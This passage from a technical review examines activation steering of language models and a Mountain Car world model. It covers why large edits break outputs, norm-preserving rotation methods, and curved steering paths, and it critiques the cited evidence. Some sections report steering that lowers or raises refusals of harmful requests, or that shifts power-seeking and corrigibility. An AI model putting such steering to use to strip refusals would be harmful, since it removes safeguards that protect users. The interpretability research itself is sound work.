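Dilution and collapse would occur even if the edited state were ordinary. Another explanation is that a large edit pushes the activation off the manifold, into a region the later layers were never trained to handle. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a formula and compares it with data.

One study measured the effect of steering on pairs of answers to the same question, one expressing the concept and one expressing its opposite. Preference is the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. Utility is the log-odds of their combined probability. If an edit changed only the model's preference, probability would move from one answer to the other and their combined probability would stay the same, so the study used a fall in combined probability as a sign of damage.

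The formula assumes that each state has a validity between 0 and 1, which measures how well the rest of the network can process it and which falls with distance from the manifold. Along the line that an edit follows, they model average validity as

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)² / L)^(−p)

Here α₀ is the point where the line meets the manifold, L sets how far validity lasts, and p sets how steeply it then falls. Positive and negative edits have separate values of all three. Utility depends on validity alone, while preference also depends on the push along the concept's direction:

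utility = c · D(α) + b

preference = (kα + c′) · D(α) + b′

The constant k measures how well the edit lines up with the concept, and the other constants are fitted to the data. Near α₀, validity is close to 1, so preference changes linearly with α and utility barely changes. Farther from α₀, validity falls roughly as |α|^(−2p), and the steering term kαD(α) varies as |α|^(1−2p). The gain in preference therefore levels off if p is ½ and shrinks again if p is larger.

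Xu and colleagues fitted these curves to Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B on three datasets. They changed the models with steering vectors, by fine-tuning some of the weights, or with LoRA, which adds small trained matrices to the weights. All three methods gave curves of similar shape. The average R², the share of variation that a curve accounts for, was between 0.94 and 0.99 for preference and 0.98 or 0.99 for utility. The lowest R² for any single fit was 0.83.

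The curve fits are weak evidence that large edits break the computation by moving states off the manifold. Counting both sides of zero, the preference curve has nine adjustable constants and the utility curve has eight, which is enough to fit many smooth curves that bend and flatten. Xu and colleagues never measured the distance to the manifold, so the data do not show that utility fell because that distance grew. Normalisation would also make both quantities level off, because its output stops changing once αv dominates. The utility score counts only two answers, so a steered model that switched to a sensible third answer would appear damaged. It is still a hypothesis that the model misreads off-manifold states, and testing it would require edits of equal length that land at different distances from the manifold.

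### Attention shifts away from the relevant tokens

In attention, each token has a query, a key and a value. The model compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, converts the resulting scores to weights with a softmax, and averages the values using those weights. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied steering vectors that researchers add to the query instead of the residual stream. Adding λr to a query q changes its score with the key k_j to

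(q · k_j + λ r · k_j) / √d

where λ is the coefficient and d is the number of entries in the query. Adding the same amount to every score leaves a softmax unchanged, so the edit matters only insofar as it favours some keys over others. It multiplies the ratio between the weights on tokens i and j by

exp(λ r · (k_i − k_j) / √d)

This factor changes exponentially with λ, so a vector that slightly favours the keys of irrelevant tokens has a mild effect at low strength but can shift most of the attention to those tokens at high strength.

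Attention is usually concentrated on a few tokens, which makes it vulnerable to steering. In texts averaging about 250 tokens, fewer than 30, which Luo and colleagues call focus tokens, received 80% of the attention. Stronger steering more often shifted attention from these tokens to the rest. In one example, a model steered toward power-seeking wrote that a maths problem did not give the price of a pizza, although the price was in the prompt.

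They tested whether this shift causes the damage by removing from the steering vector the main directions in which the keys of focus tokens differ from those of other tokens. They did this only in the 20% of attention heads most prone to the shift. An attention head is one of several attention calculations that a layer runs in parallel. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B, with "corrigibility" meaning willingness to accept correction.

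| Condition | Corrigibility (1 to 4) | Truthfulness | Science questions | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.94 | 46.1 | 66.3% | 75.2% |
| Query steering | 3.22 | 66.1 | 34.2% | 22.5% |
| Query steering, directions removed | 3.19 | 65.9 | 65.0% | 66.6% |

The changed vector steered almost as well and did far less harm. It kept most of its length, so a smaller edit does not explain the recovery. When Luo and colleagues tested the two parts of the vector separately, the part they had removed caused most of the lost accuracy. Their evidence is stronger than a fitted curve because they changed the suspected cause and saw the damage shrink. The losses in the middle row are larger than a cautious user would see, since the experiment edited every layer and used the strength that steered the most.

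Some shifting of attention is necessary for this kind of steering to work. When Luo and colleagues removed the directions that accounted for 20% of the variation among all keys, most of the steering effect disappeared. The damage was also worse in long texts. With a vector that steered the model to put its answers in quotation marks, the model retrieved a planted fact 99.5% of the time from a text of about 1,000 tokens, but only 72.6% of the time from one of about 16,000. At the longer length, the model retrieved the fact 97.8% of the time without steering and 88.2% of the time with the corrected vector.

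The analysis above covers only edits to queries. An edit to the residual stream changes the queries, keys, values and feed-forward input together, a case Luo and colleagues leave to future work. As α grows, adding the same vector at every position makes the normalised inputs, and therefore the keys, more alike. In the limit, attention can distinguish tokens by position but not by content. It is unknown whether this accounts for much of the damage at ordinary strengths.

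### Why a very small edit may do nothing

Small edits often have less effect than their size would suggest. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, rotated activations near the start of GPT-2 small in random directions, keeping their length fixed. The model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. A vector added at right angles to the activation would need to be 0.84 times as long as the activation to turn it that far. They called this region of little change around a real activation a plateau. Around randomly drawn artificial activations, predictions began to change at much smaller rotations. They also reported that edits toward other real activations took effect at smaller sizes than edits in random directions, but lost confidence in that finding after Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, introduced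 a better baseline.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved an activation in small steps from its value on one prompt to its value on another. When the prompts called for different continuations, such as "the street was very" and "the street was in", the output stayed nearly constant, jumped, and then stayed nearly constant again. With similar prompts in a small model, the output changed steadily. The jumps were sharper in larger models and after more training. Untrained models had none, so the plateaus must come from training and not from the architecture alone. Several other model families gave similar results, but Gemma did not.

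In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) repeated the procedure in GPT-2 Large while holding some components constant, to find which part of the network causes the plateaus. Fixing the output of the attention blocks made little difference, but fixing the output of the feed-forward blocks eliminated the plateaus. Each additional layer between the edit and the measurement made the plateaus flatter and the jumps steeper. A version of the model without LayerNorm had nearly identical plateaus, although its developers had fine-tuned it from a model that used LayerNorm.

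One theory says that the later layers are correcting errors. A network that stores more features than it has dimensions must let their directions overlap, so each active feature adds a little noise to the others. The network would need to suppress this noise while still responding to real features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this on six models, including Gemma 2 9B. They measured the angle at which an edit leaves the plateau, first along two concept directions separately and then along mixtures of the two. If only size mattered, a mixture would leave the plateau at the same rescaled size as a pure direction. Instead, mixtures had to go farther. The boundary fitted the equation

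x^p + y^p = 1

where x and y are the amounts of each direction as fractions of what it needs by itself. An exponent of 2 gives a circle, which means no preference for pure directions. The median was 2.30 for concept directions and 2.02 for random ones. The effect is consistent but small, since at an exponent of 2.3 an even mixture has to go only about 5% farther than a pure direction. Differences between individual directions were much larger. By one measure, the most responsive directions were about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive, so two edits of equal length can have very different effects.

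Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that plateaus could also come from general robustness, or from later layers moving off-manifold states back onto the manifold. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found signs of such a return in models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They created artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones and passed them through the network. At many layers the artificial activations shrank while real ones grew, but after more layers the artificial activations' growth rate approached that of real ones. Networks therefore process unnatural states differently, as the validity-decay account assumes, but later layers seem to repair some of the difference. This may be why models tolerate moderate edits.

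Finlayson and colleagues describe each real activation as lying in a basin, a region whose states the later layers draw closer together, with barriers between basins. On this view, steering works by moving an activation into a neighbouring basin, and it fails when the edit stops short or overshoots. They tested this by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese, choosing the steering strength for each token so that the activation landed at the bottom of the next basin. On text unlike that used for tuning, the model's top choice was still a non-Chinese token 6.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the best fixed strength and 3.9% when the ideal strength for each token was picked in hindsight. This suggests that the basins carry some information about the right edit size, though the method achieved less than half of the improvement possible with hindsight.

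A weak edit can seem to do nothing even without a plateau. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that steering may raise the probability of a concept's words while leaving them too unlikely to appear in sampled text. Xu and colleagues found no plateau in preference, which changed linearly from the smallest edits onward. However, they edited middle layers along directions chosen for the concept, and plateaus are most pronounced for edits near the start of a network. A researcher who sees no change in the output should therefore check the probabilities before concluding that the edit had no effect.

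### Which causes could affect other networks?

Two of the causes depend on a softmax. Probability can concentrate on a few options only if the network assigns probabilities to discrete options. This includes world models that predict discrete codes but not those that output continuous values directly. Attention can shift only if the network has attention, as transformer-based world models do.

Dilution requires normalisation, but not attention or a softmax. If a network normalises the edited vector before using it, a large enough edit makes the vector's original content too small to have much effect. The network can still get information from other inputs, such as the actions a world model receives at each step. Without normalisation, a large edit increases the inputs to the next layer without shrinking the original content, and the damage may look quite different.

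Any trained network could process unfamiliar states incorrectly, because training covers only some of the states that an edit can produce. That makes this explanation the most relevant to world models, although it has the weakest direct evidence. Plateaus could also be widespread, since in GPT-2 Large they depended on ordinary feed-forward layers. The plateaus became sharper with each layer an edit passed through, and a recurrent world model applies the same layers at each step of a rollout. Repeated steps might therefore erase a small edit or carry it across a boundary, but the plateau experiments all used language models.

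## Does matching norms prevent the breakdown?

Researchers have tried to make large edits safer by controlling vector lengths in two ways that are easy to confuse. Norm matching scales the added vector to a reference length. Norm preservation changes the activation's direction but keeps its length fixed. An edit can do one without the other. For example, adding a vector of length 100 at right angles to an activation of length 100 matches the norm, but the result has length of about 141.

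### Scaling the added vector

Norm matching usually takes the activation's own length as the reference:

h ← h + c ‖h‖ v̂

Here v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length 1, and c is the relative strength. Larger models have longer residual stream vectors, so *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) uses this formula to steer models of different sizes toward concepts such as Paris at comparable strengths.

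The forum post *calibrating activation vectors using norm* uses the same idea to avoid tuning a coefficient by hand for each layer. It records the average activation norm at each layer on a small set of prompts, and sets

α = m · (average norm at the layer) / √d

where d is the number of entries in an activation and m is an adjustable multiplier. The √d comes from geometry: a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√d with an activation. With 4,096 entries, m = 1 gives a relative strength of 1/64, or 1.6%, at each layer.

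The post describes steering four instruction-tuned models (Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral) toward and away from safe behaviour by adding the vector at layers between 40% and 90% of each model's depth. At m = 1, the safety score rose from 89.6% to 97.3% in Qwen and from 98.9% to 100% in Gemma. At m = 3, all four models collapsed.

Calibration may have put the four models on a common scale, but it didn't prevent the collapse, and someone still has to choose m. Each edit at m = 3 is only about 5% of the activation's length, but the residual stream carries every edit forward, so they accumulate. In a 32-layer model, the edited range covers about 16 layers. If the vectors all point the same way, their sum could approach 75% of the activation's length. In the post, steering only the last token was weaker but more stable than steering every token. The post doesn't compare calibrated vectors with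 uncalibrated ones, so it can't establish how much calibration helped.

The activation norm may also be a poor reference length. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steers emotion in a model that processes images and text. At the three layers it edits, activation norms average about 244 to 391, while the difference vectors between emotional and neutral inputs are 33 to 59 long. Scaling a vector to the full activation norm would make it about seven times as long as the difference it came from. *FearCaut-Qwen* predicts that this would produce degenerate text and rejects the full norm as its unit. It also calls such an edit seven times larger than any contrast in the data, which is an overstatement because individual differences can be longer than their average.

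### Keeping the total length fixed

The simplest way to preserve the norm is to add the vector and then rescale the result:

h′ = ‖h‖ · (h + αv) / ‖h + αv‖

*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) combines this step with a clamp, a limit on how far the activation may extend along v. Together they clearly improved fluency when the paper steered models away from toxicity or toward fear or sadness. The paper tested the two only as a pair, so either could account for the improvement.

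Other methods rotate the activation. *Angular Steering* does so within a fixed plane:

1. After each normalisation layer, it computes a difference-of-means vector for the behaviour. The vector most similar to those from the other layers becomes the first axis, b₁.
2. It finds the main direction in which these vectors vary from layer to layer and removes any overlap with b₁. This gives the second axis, b₂.
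3. It splits the activation into a part p that lies in the plane and a remainder q at right angles to the plane.
4. It turns p to a chosen angle θ without changing its length, and adds q back.

The result is

h′ = q + ‖p‖ (cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

By Pythagoras, ‖h′‖² = ‖q‖² + ‖p‖² = ‖h‖², so the norm stays the same. The size of the edit can never exceed 2‖p‖. If the activation has length 100 and p has length 20, a quarter turn in the plane moves the activation by 28 and turns it by only 16 degrees overall. The method rotates the normalised copy that each attention or feed-forward block takes as input, so it does not edit the residual stream directly. An adaptive version rotates only activations that already point toward b₁.

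*Angular Steering* tested six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, in 10-degree steps around the full circle. Each model refused harmful requests more often on one side of the circle and less often on the opposite side. Under the basic method, models with 7 billion parameters or more stayed coherent at every angle. The two 3-billion-parameter models often produced incoherent text over wide arcs, sometimes with refusals in a language other than the prompt's. The adaptive version kept perplexity closer to normal and mostly preserved benchmark accuracy, but Qwen2.5 3B still lost accuracy between 160 and 280 degrees. The paper suggests that small models pack several features into the same plane, so a rotation disturbs all of them.

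Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, instead attribute the breakdown to changes in the norm. They argue that Angular Steering's formula fails to preserve the norm, but their proof has a gap. They show that the formula can move an activation even at θ = 0, and infer that the activation's length must have changed. However, a rotation moves a vector without changing its length, and the calculation above shows that this formula also preserves length.

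Selective Steering differs from Angular Steering in two other ways. It turns every activation by the same angle, whereas Angular Steering turns every activation to the same angle. If two activations lie at 10 and 50 degrees in the plane, a target of 90 degrees puts both at 90 and erases the 40-degree difference between them, while a turn of 90 degrees takes them to 100 and 140. Selective Steering also edits only the layers where the average activations for the two contrasting sets of prompts have opposite signs along b₁.

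Dang and Ngo compared the methods on eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. For four of these models, the table shows the share of four-token sequences that repeat an earlier one, averaged over all angles.

| Model | Angular Steering | Adaptive version | Selective Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
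| Gemma 2 9B | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.15 |

All three methods preserve the norm of the vector they rotate, yet on Gemma 2 2B their outputs range from almost no repetition to almost all repetition. Which layers and tokens a method edits, and where it rotates the vectors to, must matter a great deal. The near-total repetition in Gemma 2 9B also conflicts with *Angular Steering*, which reported coherent text from models of that size.

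In a further experiment, Dang and Ngo used the same layers and the same θ with both formulas. Qwen2.5 3B still refused 98% of the time with Angular Steering's formula and never with their own. They attribute the difference to norm preservation, but both formulas preserve the norm, so the result is not evidence about norms. θ sets the final angle in one formula and the amount of rotation in the other, and they had chosen the value that worked best with theirs.

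You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, rotate the whole activation toward the target direction, not only the part in a fixed plane. If ω is the angle between the activation and the target, and t is the fraction of that angle to cover, the new direction is

[sin((1 − t)ω) · ĥ + sin(tω) · v̂] / sin ω

where ĥ is the activation scaled to length 1. The method then restores the original length. A gate sets t separately for each token: it leaves the activation alone unless it points far enough toward the unwanted side, and rotates it further the more it does.

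The method was tested on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The free-text score in the table is the rate of truthful answers multiplied by the rate of informative answers.

| Model | Test | No steering | Addition | Spherical Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Multiple choice | 38.2 | 40.5 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free text | 48.2 | 49.7 | 54.6 |
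| Qwen2.5 7B | Multiple choice | 39.2 | 43.2 | 51.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Free text | 74.4 | 68.0 | 77.8 |

Spherical Steering did best in every row, and ordinary addition lowered the free-text score in Qwen but not in Llama. But Spherical Steering adds a gate as well as a rotation, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the norm. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) comes closer. It replaced the rotation in a safety-steering method with a matched addition, and the addition protected the model less well against harmful prompts than the rotation did. Both versions left the activations for harmless prompts mostly unchanged.

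### Separating angle from length

Aparin and Gaintseva ran the most direct test of norm preservation, varying the angle and the length of the edited activation separately. They describe each edit by the cosine between the edited activation and the concept direction, and by the ratio of the activation's length after the edit to its length before. Their six methods combine these two quantities in different ways.

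| Method | What it does to each token | Keeps the norm? | Same final cosine for every token? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Adds a fixed vector | No | No |
| Renormalised addition | Adds a fixed vector, then restores the length | Yes | No |
| Matched addition | Adds as much of the vector as the target cosine requires | No | Yes |
| Fixed-angle rotation | Turns the activation by a fixed angle | Yes | No |
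| Spherical rotation | Turns the activation to the target cosine | Yes | Yes |
| Scaled spherical rotation | Does the same, then multiplies the length by β | Only if β = 1 | Yes |

The study tested seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on four datasets: one for truthfulness, one for toxicity and two for sentiment. It edited every token's activations at a single layer, three-quarters of the way through each model. It measured damage by accuracy on 300 MMLU questions and by perplexity on Wikipedia passages, divided by the unsteered model's perplexity.

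The probe results support the idea behind rotation. Direction carries nearly all the information about these concepts, and probes given only the norm scored between 45% and 58%, where guessing gives 50%. A method can therefore steer without changing the norm.

But an edit also affects everything else the activation contains. Suppose an activation has length 100 and starts at right angles to the concept direction, with a cosine of 0. Three of the methods can bring it to a cosine of 0.7:

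| Edit | Length along the concept | Length of the other content | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Matched addition | 98 | 100 | 140 |
| Spherical rotation | 70 | 71 | 100 |
| Spherical rotation, β = 1.2 | 84 | 86 | 120 |

All three edited activations point in the same direction. Addition leaves the original content at its full length of 100. Strict rotation keeps the total length fixed, so it shrinks the original content to 71 to make room for the concept. Scaling the rotated activation by 1.2 raises the original content to 86.

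The measured damage followed the same order. At high target cosines, spherical rotation raised perplexity much more than matched addition did, and matched addition often kept MMLU accuracy higher. Varying β gave the following average perplexity ratios, where 1 means no damage.

| Target cosine | β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 (norm preserved) | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
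| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

For an activation that starts at a cosine of 0, these targets correspond to additions with relative strengths of about 0.10, 0.31, 0.58 and 0.98. At the two weaker settings, the activation's length hardly mattered. At a target of 0.7, scaling by 1.2 lowered perplexity by a factor of 1.8 and was the best of the four values in every test run. Because 1.2 was also the largest value tested, an even longer activation might have done better.

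That improvement still left perplexity at 84 times its normal level. The target cosine had a far larger effect than β. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0.5 at a fixed norm cut perplexity from 152 to 8 times its normal level. It also improved the steering, with scores on the target tasks rising by 6.7 percentage points at 0.5 but by only 3.5 at 0.7. These perplexity figures are averages, and models differed widely. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, perplexity at a target cosine of 0.7 was 453 times normal with the norm preserved and 282 times normal with β = 1.2.

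Preserving the norm did not reliably help the methods that apply the same edit to every token. Addition and renormalised addition gave similar results in the paper, although Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) write in a blog post that renormalisation makes the text worse. Fixed-angle rotation and renormalised addition both preserve the norm, but at high strengths rotation raised perplexity far more.

The first token of the prompt could explain part of that gap, though the study does not test this. In Llama and Qwen models, this token's activation can be many times longer than the others, so adding a fixed vector barely changes its direction, even if the method then restores its length. A fixed-angle rotation turns it as far as any other activation. Attention heads often direct spare attention to this token, so rotating it may disrupt attention throughout the text.

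### Why length can matter after normalisation

In the worked example, normalisation gives the next attention block the same input for all three edited activations, so the block computes the same update. Yet the activations' length affected perplexity.

Aparin and Gaintseva hypothesize that an activation with a larger norm has more capacity, so the concept leaves more room for other content. This cannot apply to the next block's input, where the concept and the other content have the same shares whatever the activation's norm.

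A more specific explanation is that each block adds its output to the unnormalised stream, where length still matters, although this too is an inference that no experiment here tests. If the next block adds an update of length 20, the original content in the unedited model is five times as long as the update. Matched addition keeps that ratio at 5, strict rotation lowers it to 3.6, and scaling by 1.2 gives 4.3. Strict rotation therefore gives later updates more weight relative to the original content, and the blocks compute those updates from an input that the edit has distorted.

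Two other results fit this account. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved a bound on the size of later updates, which means those updates change a longer activation proportionally less. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) argues that a layer must write an update about as long as the existing stream to overwrite it. Shrinking the original content therefore makes it easier to overwrite. The effect may come mainly from the end of the network. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that in Llama 3.1 70B, layers in the second half change the stream relatively little, except for the last few.

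Length can also affect how confident a model's predictions are. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) studied neurons that write long vectors in directions with little direct effect on the choice of token. These vectors lengthen the stream, so the final normalisation shrinks everything else in it. This narrows the gaps between token scores and makes the probabilities more even without changing their order. The paper tested this by removing six such neurons one at a time, with and without letting the normalisation respond. Removing them changed the model's loss much more when the normalisation could respond, which was not the case for 100 randomly chosen neurons. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that removing the neurons had almost no effect in models without LayerNorm.

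This suggests that a longer activation could lower perplexity just by making a damaged model less confident. Perplexity heavily penalises confident mistakes, so it can fall without the predictions getting any better. Lower confidence can't explain the whole benefit, though, because matched addition also preserved more MMLU accuracy, which depends only on how the model ranks the answers.

### A normal norm does not make a state normal

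A random vector can have the same norm as a real activation without representing anything. Aparin and Gaintseva tested a milder version of this problem by changing the rest of an activation's content while holding fixed its norm and its cosine with the concept, the two quantities that these methods control. They turned that content by 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, from where spherical rotation leaves it, and perplexity rose by a further 22% on average. Turns toward random directions raised it least, by 15% to 21%, and turns along the main directions of variation in the activations raised it most, by 32% to 43%.

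*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* reports from experiments on 100 concepts that some regions of activation space around the steering direction help to activate the concept, while others suppress or delay it. Difference vectors cannot be used to tell these regions apart, so the same edit, even in the right direction, can work on one input and fail on another.

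Researchers also need to know the usual range of norms in the model they edit. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* treats activations as points on a sphere and restores the norm after every edit, because norms vary little in the models it studies. In Aparin and Gaintseva's data, the standard deviation of the norm at the last prompt token was about 8% of the mean for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, but 53% for Gemma 2 9B. An activation with a norm 40% above average would therefore be an extreme outlier in Llama but unremarkable in Gemma.

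When matched addition turns an average activation from a cosine of 0 to 0.7, the result has an abnormal norm for Llama, while a strictly rotated activation has a normal one. Yet across the seven models, matched addition generally did less damage than rotation at high strengths. The norm alone therefore doesn't show whether the rest of the network can still process the edited state.

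## Does the path of an edit matter as well as its length?

An activation of normal length can still be one that no input produces, so some researchers control the path an edit takes. The usual edit moves the activation in a straight line. If ordinary activations lie on a curve, that line can start and end on the curve but leave it in between, so a half-strength edit can do more damage than a full-strength one.

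### How a straight line leaves the curve

Suppose the weekday loop in Llama 3.1 8B were a perfect circle of radius 1, with the seven days evenly spaced. Adding the difference between the Thursday and Monday averages to the Monday average moves it to the Thursday average. The start and end points are both ordinary states, and the edit is only as long as the natural distance between them. But at half strength, the same edit leaves the activation near the centre of the circle, far from all seven days.

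| Days apart | Distance from the circle at half strength | Length along the circle, divided by straight-line length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 1.38 |

Short straight edits stay close to the curve. If the curve bends like a circle of radius R, a short straight edit of length c is about c²/(8R) away from it at the halfway point, so halving the edit cuts that gap to a quarter. *PersonaManifold* (2026), which steers language models between personas, uses the ratio in the last column to predict when a curved path will help. The two paths nearly coincide when the ratio is low, but when it is high, the straight path crosses regions that contain no observed persona, where the model behaves incoherently.

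### Steering along a fitted curve

Wurgaft and colleagues tested whether following the curve gives more natural outputs. For weekdays, their method has four steps:

1. Record the activation at the last token of 49 questions, at layer 28 of 32, and keep the 64 directions in which these activations vary most.
2. Average the activations for each correct answer, and fit a smooth closed curve through the seven averages.
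3. Move along the curve from one day to another in 50 steps. At each step, replace the 64 components of a prompt's activation with those of the point on the curve, and leave the rest unchanged.
4. Compare the model's answer probabilities with those it gives without any edit.

They did the same for the months of the year, and used open curves for letters of the alphabet and people's ages. The comparison method, linear steering, moved in a straight line between the same averages.

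Probability passed through Tuesday and Wednesday in order along the curve from Monday to Thursday. On straight paths, it jumped between non-adjacent days, which Wurgaft and colleagues call teleportation. Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated tokens became more probable than any single answer.

To score the paths, they fitted a second curve through the unedited model's average answer probabilities. When the right answer is Friday, for example, the model gives most of the probability to Friday and some to Thursday and Saturday, so these averages also form a loop. The distance between a steered output p and a natural output q is

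d(p, q) = −log Σ √(pᵢ qᵢ)

The distance between p and q is zero if they are identical, and 0.35 if p is split evenly between two days and q puts all its probability on one of them. The naturalness score is the sum of the distances from each of the 50 steered outputs to the nearest point on the second curve, so lower is better.

| Task | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
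| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The curved path scores 2.6 to 3 times better on every task, but the practical difference varies by task. The sum inside the logarithm measures overlap, with 1 meaning identical outputs. Dividing the weekday scores by 50 steps gives a typical overlap of 0.98 on the straight path and 0.99 on the curved one. For ages, the overlaps are 0.76 and 0.90.

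The score also does not measure order. An edit that jumped directly from a normal Monday output to a normal Thursday output would score perfectly, as would an edit that did nothing. The sequence of answers is therefore separate evidence, and the curved path differs most visibly there.

### Did the path make the difference?

The two methods differ in more than their paths. Linear steering replaced all 4,096 numbers in the activation, while manifold steering replaced only 64 components and kept everything else the prompt had produced. Manifold steering's better scores could come from the content it kept.

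In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) removed this difference by confining both paths to the same 64 dimensions. Their scores are not directly comparable with those above, but lower is again better.

| Task | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.1014 | 0.1011 |
| Months | 0.1116 | 0.1152 |
| Letters | 0.0261 | 0.0232 |
| Ages | 0.1882 | 0.2076 |

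The curved path's advantage almost disappears. The weekday result is weak evidence because neither path steered well. At the end, the target day had a probability of only 5% and was the top answer for 29% of pairs. Weak steering can't explain the results for months and ages, where both paths made the target the top answer every time and the straight path scored slightly better. Still, the curved path for ages passed through 95% of the ages in between, which doesn't count toward the score.

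A second experiment by Wurgaft and colleagues is better evidence that the path matters. They chose a natural sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, starting from the straight line and changing only 32 of the 64 components. The search moved toward the fitted curve. On a measure of closeness where 1 is a perfect match, the resulting weekday paths scored 0.77 and straight lines in the same 64 dimensions scored 0.42. For ages, the scores were 0.47 and 0.24. The match is far from complete, but the number of edited components can't explain this result.

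### Do the states between the averages mean anything?

A curve through seven averages still crosses the gaps between them, where activations may be as unlike the model's usual ones as those on a straight line. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), using the same weekday curve in Llama 3.1 8B. They edited the weekday token at layer 2 in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." Equal steps along the curve changed the output little near each day and a lot between days, so the output changed in seven jumps. Edits at layer 28 produced a smoother change. The smooth transitions that Wurgaft and colleagues saw may therefore depend on editing close to the output, where few layers remain to sharpen the differences.

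Gupta and colleagues then looked for inputs that would fill the gaps:

- **Time of day.** Late Monday might lie between Monday and Tuesday. In prompts that gave a clock time, the time moved the activation around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart.
- **Uncertainty.** Prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" moved the activation toward the centre of the circle, along the spoke of one of the two days. They did not move it around the rim.
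- **Ordinary text.** Weekday activations from about 33,000 web excerpts were widely scattered. After subtracting the shift that each context gave to all seven days, they formed seven clusters with gaps between them.

The time-of-day experiment also compared edits of equal length. Moving halfway to the next day along the curve changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An edit of the same length along the off-circle difference between "late" and "early" prompts moved the prediction 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier, depending on the edit's sign. An edit of that length in a random direction had almost no effect.

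A fitted curve can pass through states with no meaning of their own. Weekdays may be an unusually bad case, because nothing lies between Monday and Tuesday for the model to represent. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts to future work. A car's position is a continuous concept, and a world model's data includes closely spaced values of it.

### The Mountain Car experiment

Wurgaft and colleagues trained a world model on Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car must rock back and forth to build enough momentum to leave a valley. Its position runs from −1.2, at a wall on the left, to 0.6 on the right. The model predicts the next frame in three steps:

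1. An encoder compresses the current image, of 128 by 128 pixels, into 64 numbers and applies LayerNorm to them.
2. A recurrent network combines this encoder state with the action (push left, push right or neither) and its memory of earlier frames. The result is an updated memory, also of 64 numbers.
3. A decoder turns the memory into an image of what will change, and the model adds that image to the current frame.

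To find the manifold, they collected encoder states from 100 episodes and labelled each with the car's true position. They divided the track into 100 short intervals, averaged the states in each, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The curve nearly closes on itself because the encoder states for the wall and the goal are close in a straight line, even though the two positions are far apart on the track.

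The edit moved the encoder state in 20 steps from position −0.4, near the bottom of the valley, to 0.4, high on the right-hand slope. Midway along the straight path, the decoded frames showed a blurred car or one with no clear position, as if several positions were superimposed, and then the car jumped to its destination. Along the curve, the car moved smoothly up the hill.

These frames are good evidence that the path can matter in a world model, since both paths had the same start and end. But they show only one pair of positions, and the experiment did not score image quality. A researcher who saw only the straight path might wrongly conclude that the model has no clear representation of positions between −0.4 and 0.4.

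The numerical results are weaker evidence, because Wurgaft and colleagues did not calculate "behaviour" from the predicted frames. They calculated it from distances between encoder states:

P(position b) ∝ exp(−‖v − μ_b‖ / 0.5)

Here v is the edited encoder state and μ_b is the point on the fitted curve for position b. The measure does not use the recurrent network or the decoder. It favours the curve by construction, because a state on the curve is close to the points for one position and gets a concentrated distribution, while a state far from the curve tends to get a spread-out one.

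This affects two results. Distances along the curve of encoder states had a correlation of 0.996 with distances along the "behaviour" curve, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. When Wurgaft and colleagues searched for encoder states that would produce natural "behaviour", the resulting paths lay on average 0.29 from the fitted curve, compared with 2.22 for straight lines. This agreement mostly shows that the formula and the curve use the same distances, whereas a similar agreement in the language-model experiments was a finding about the network, because the remaining layers produced the outputs.

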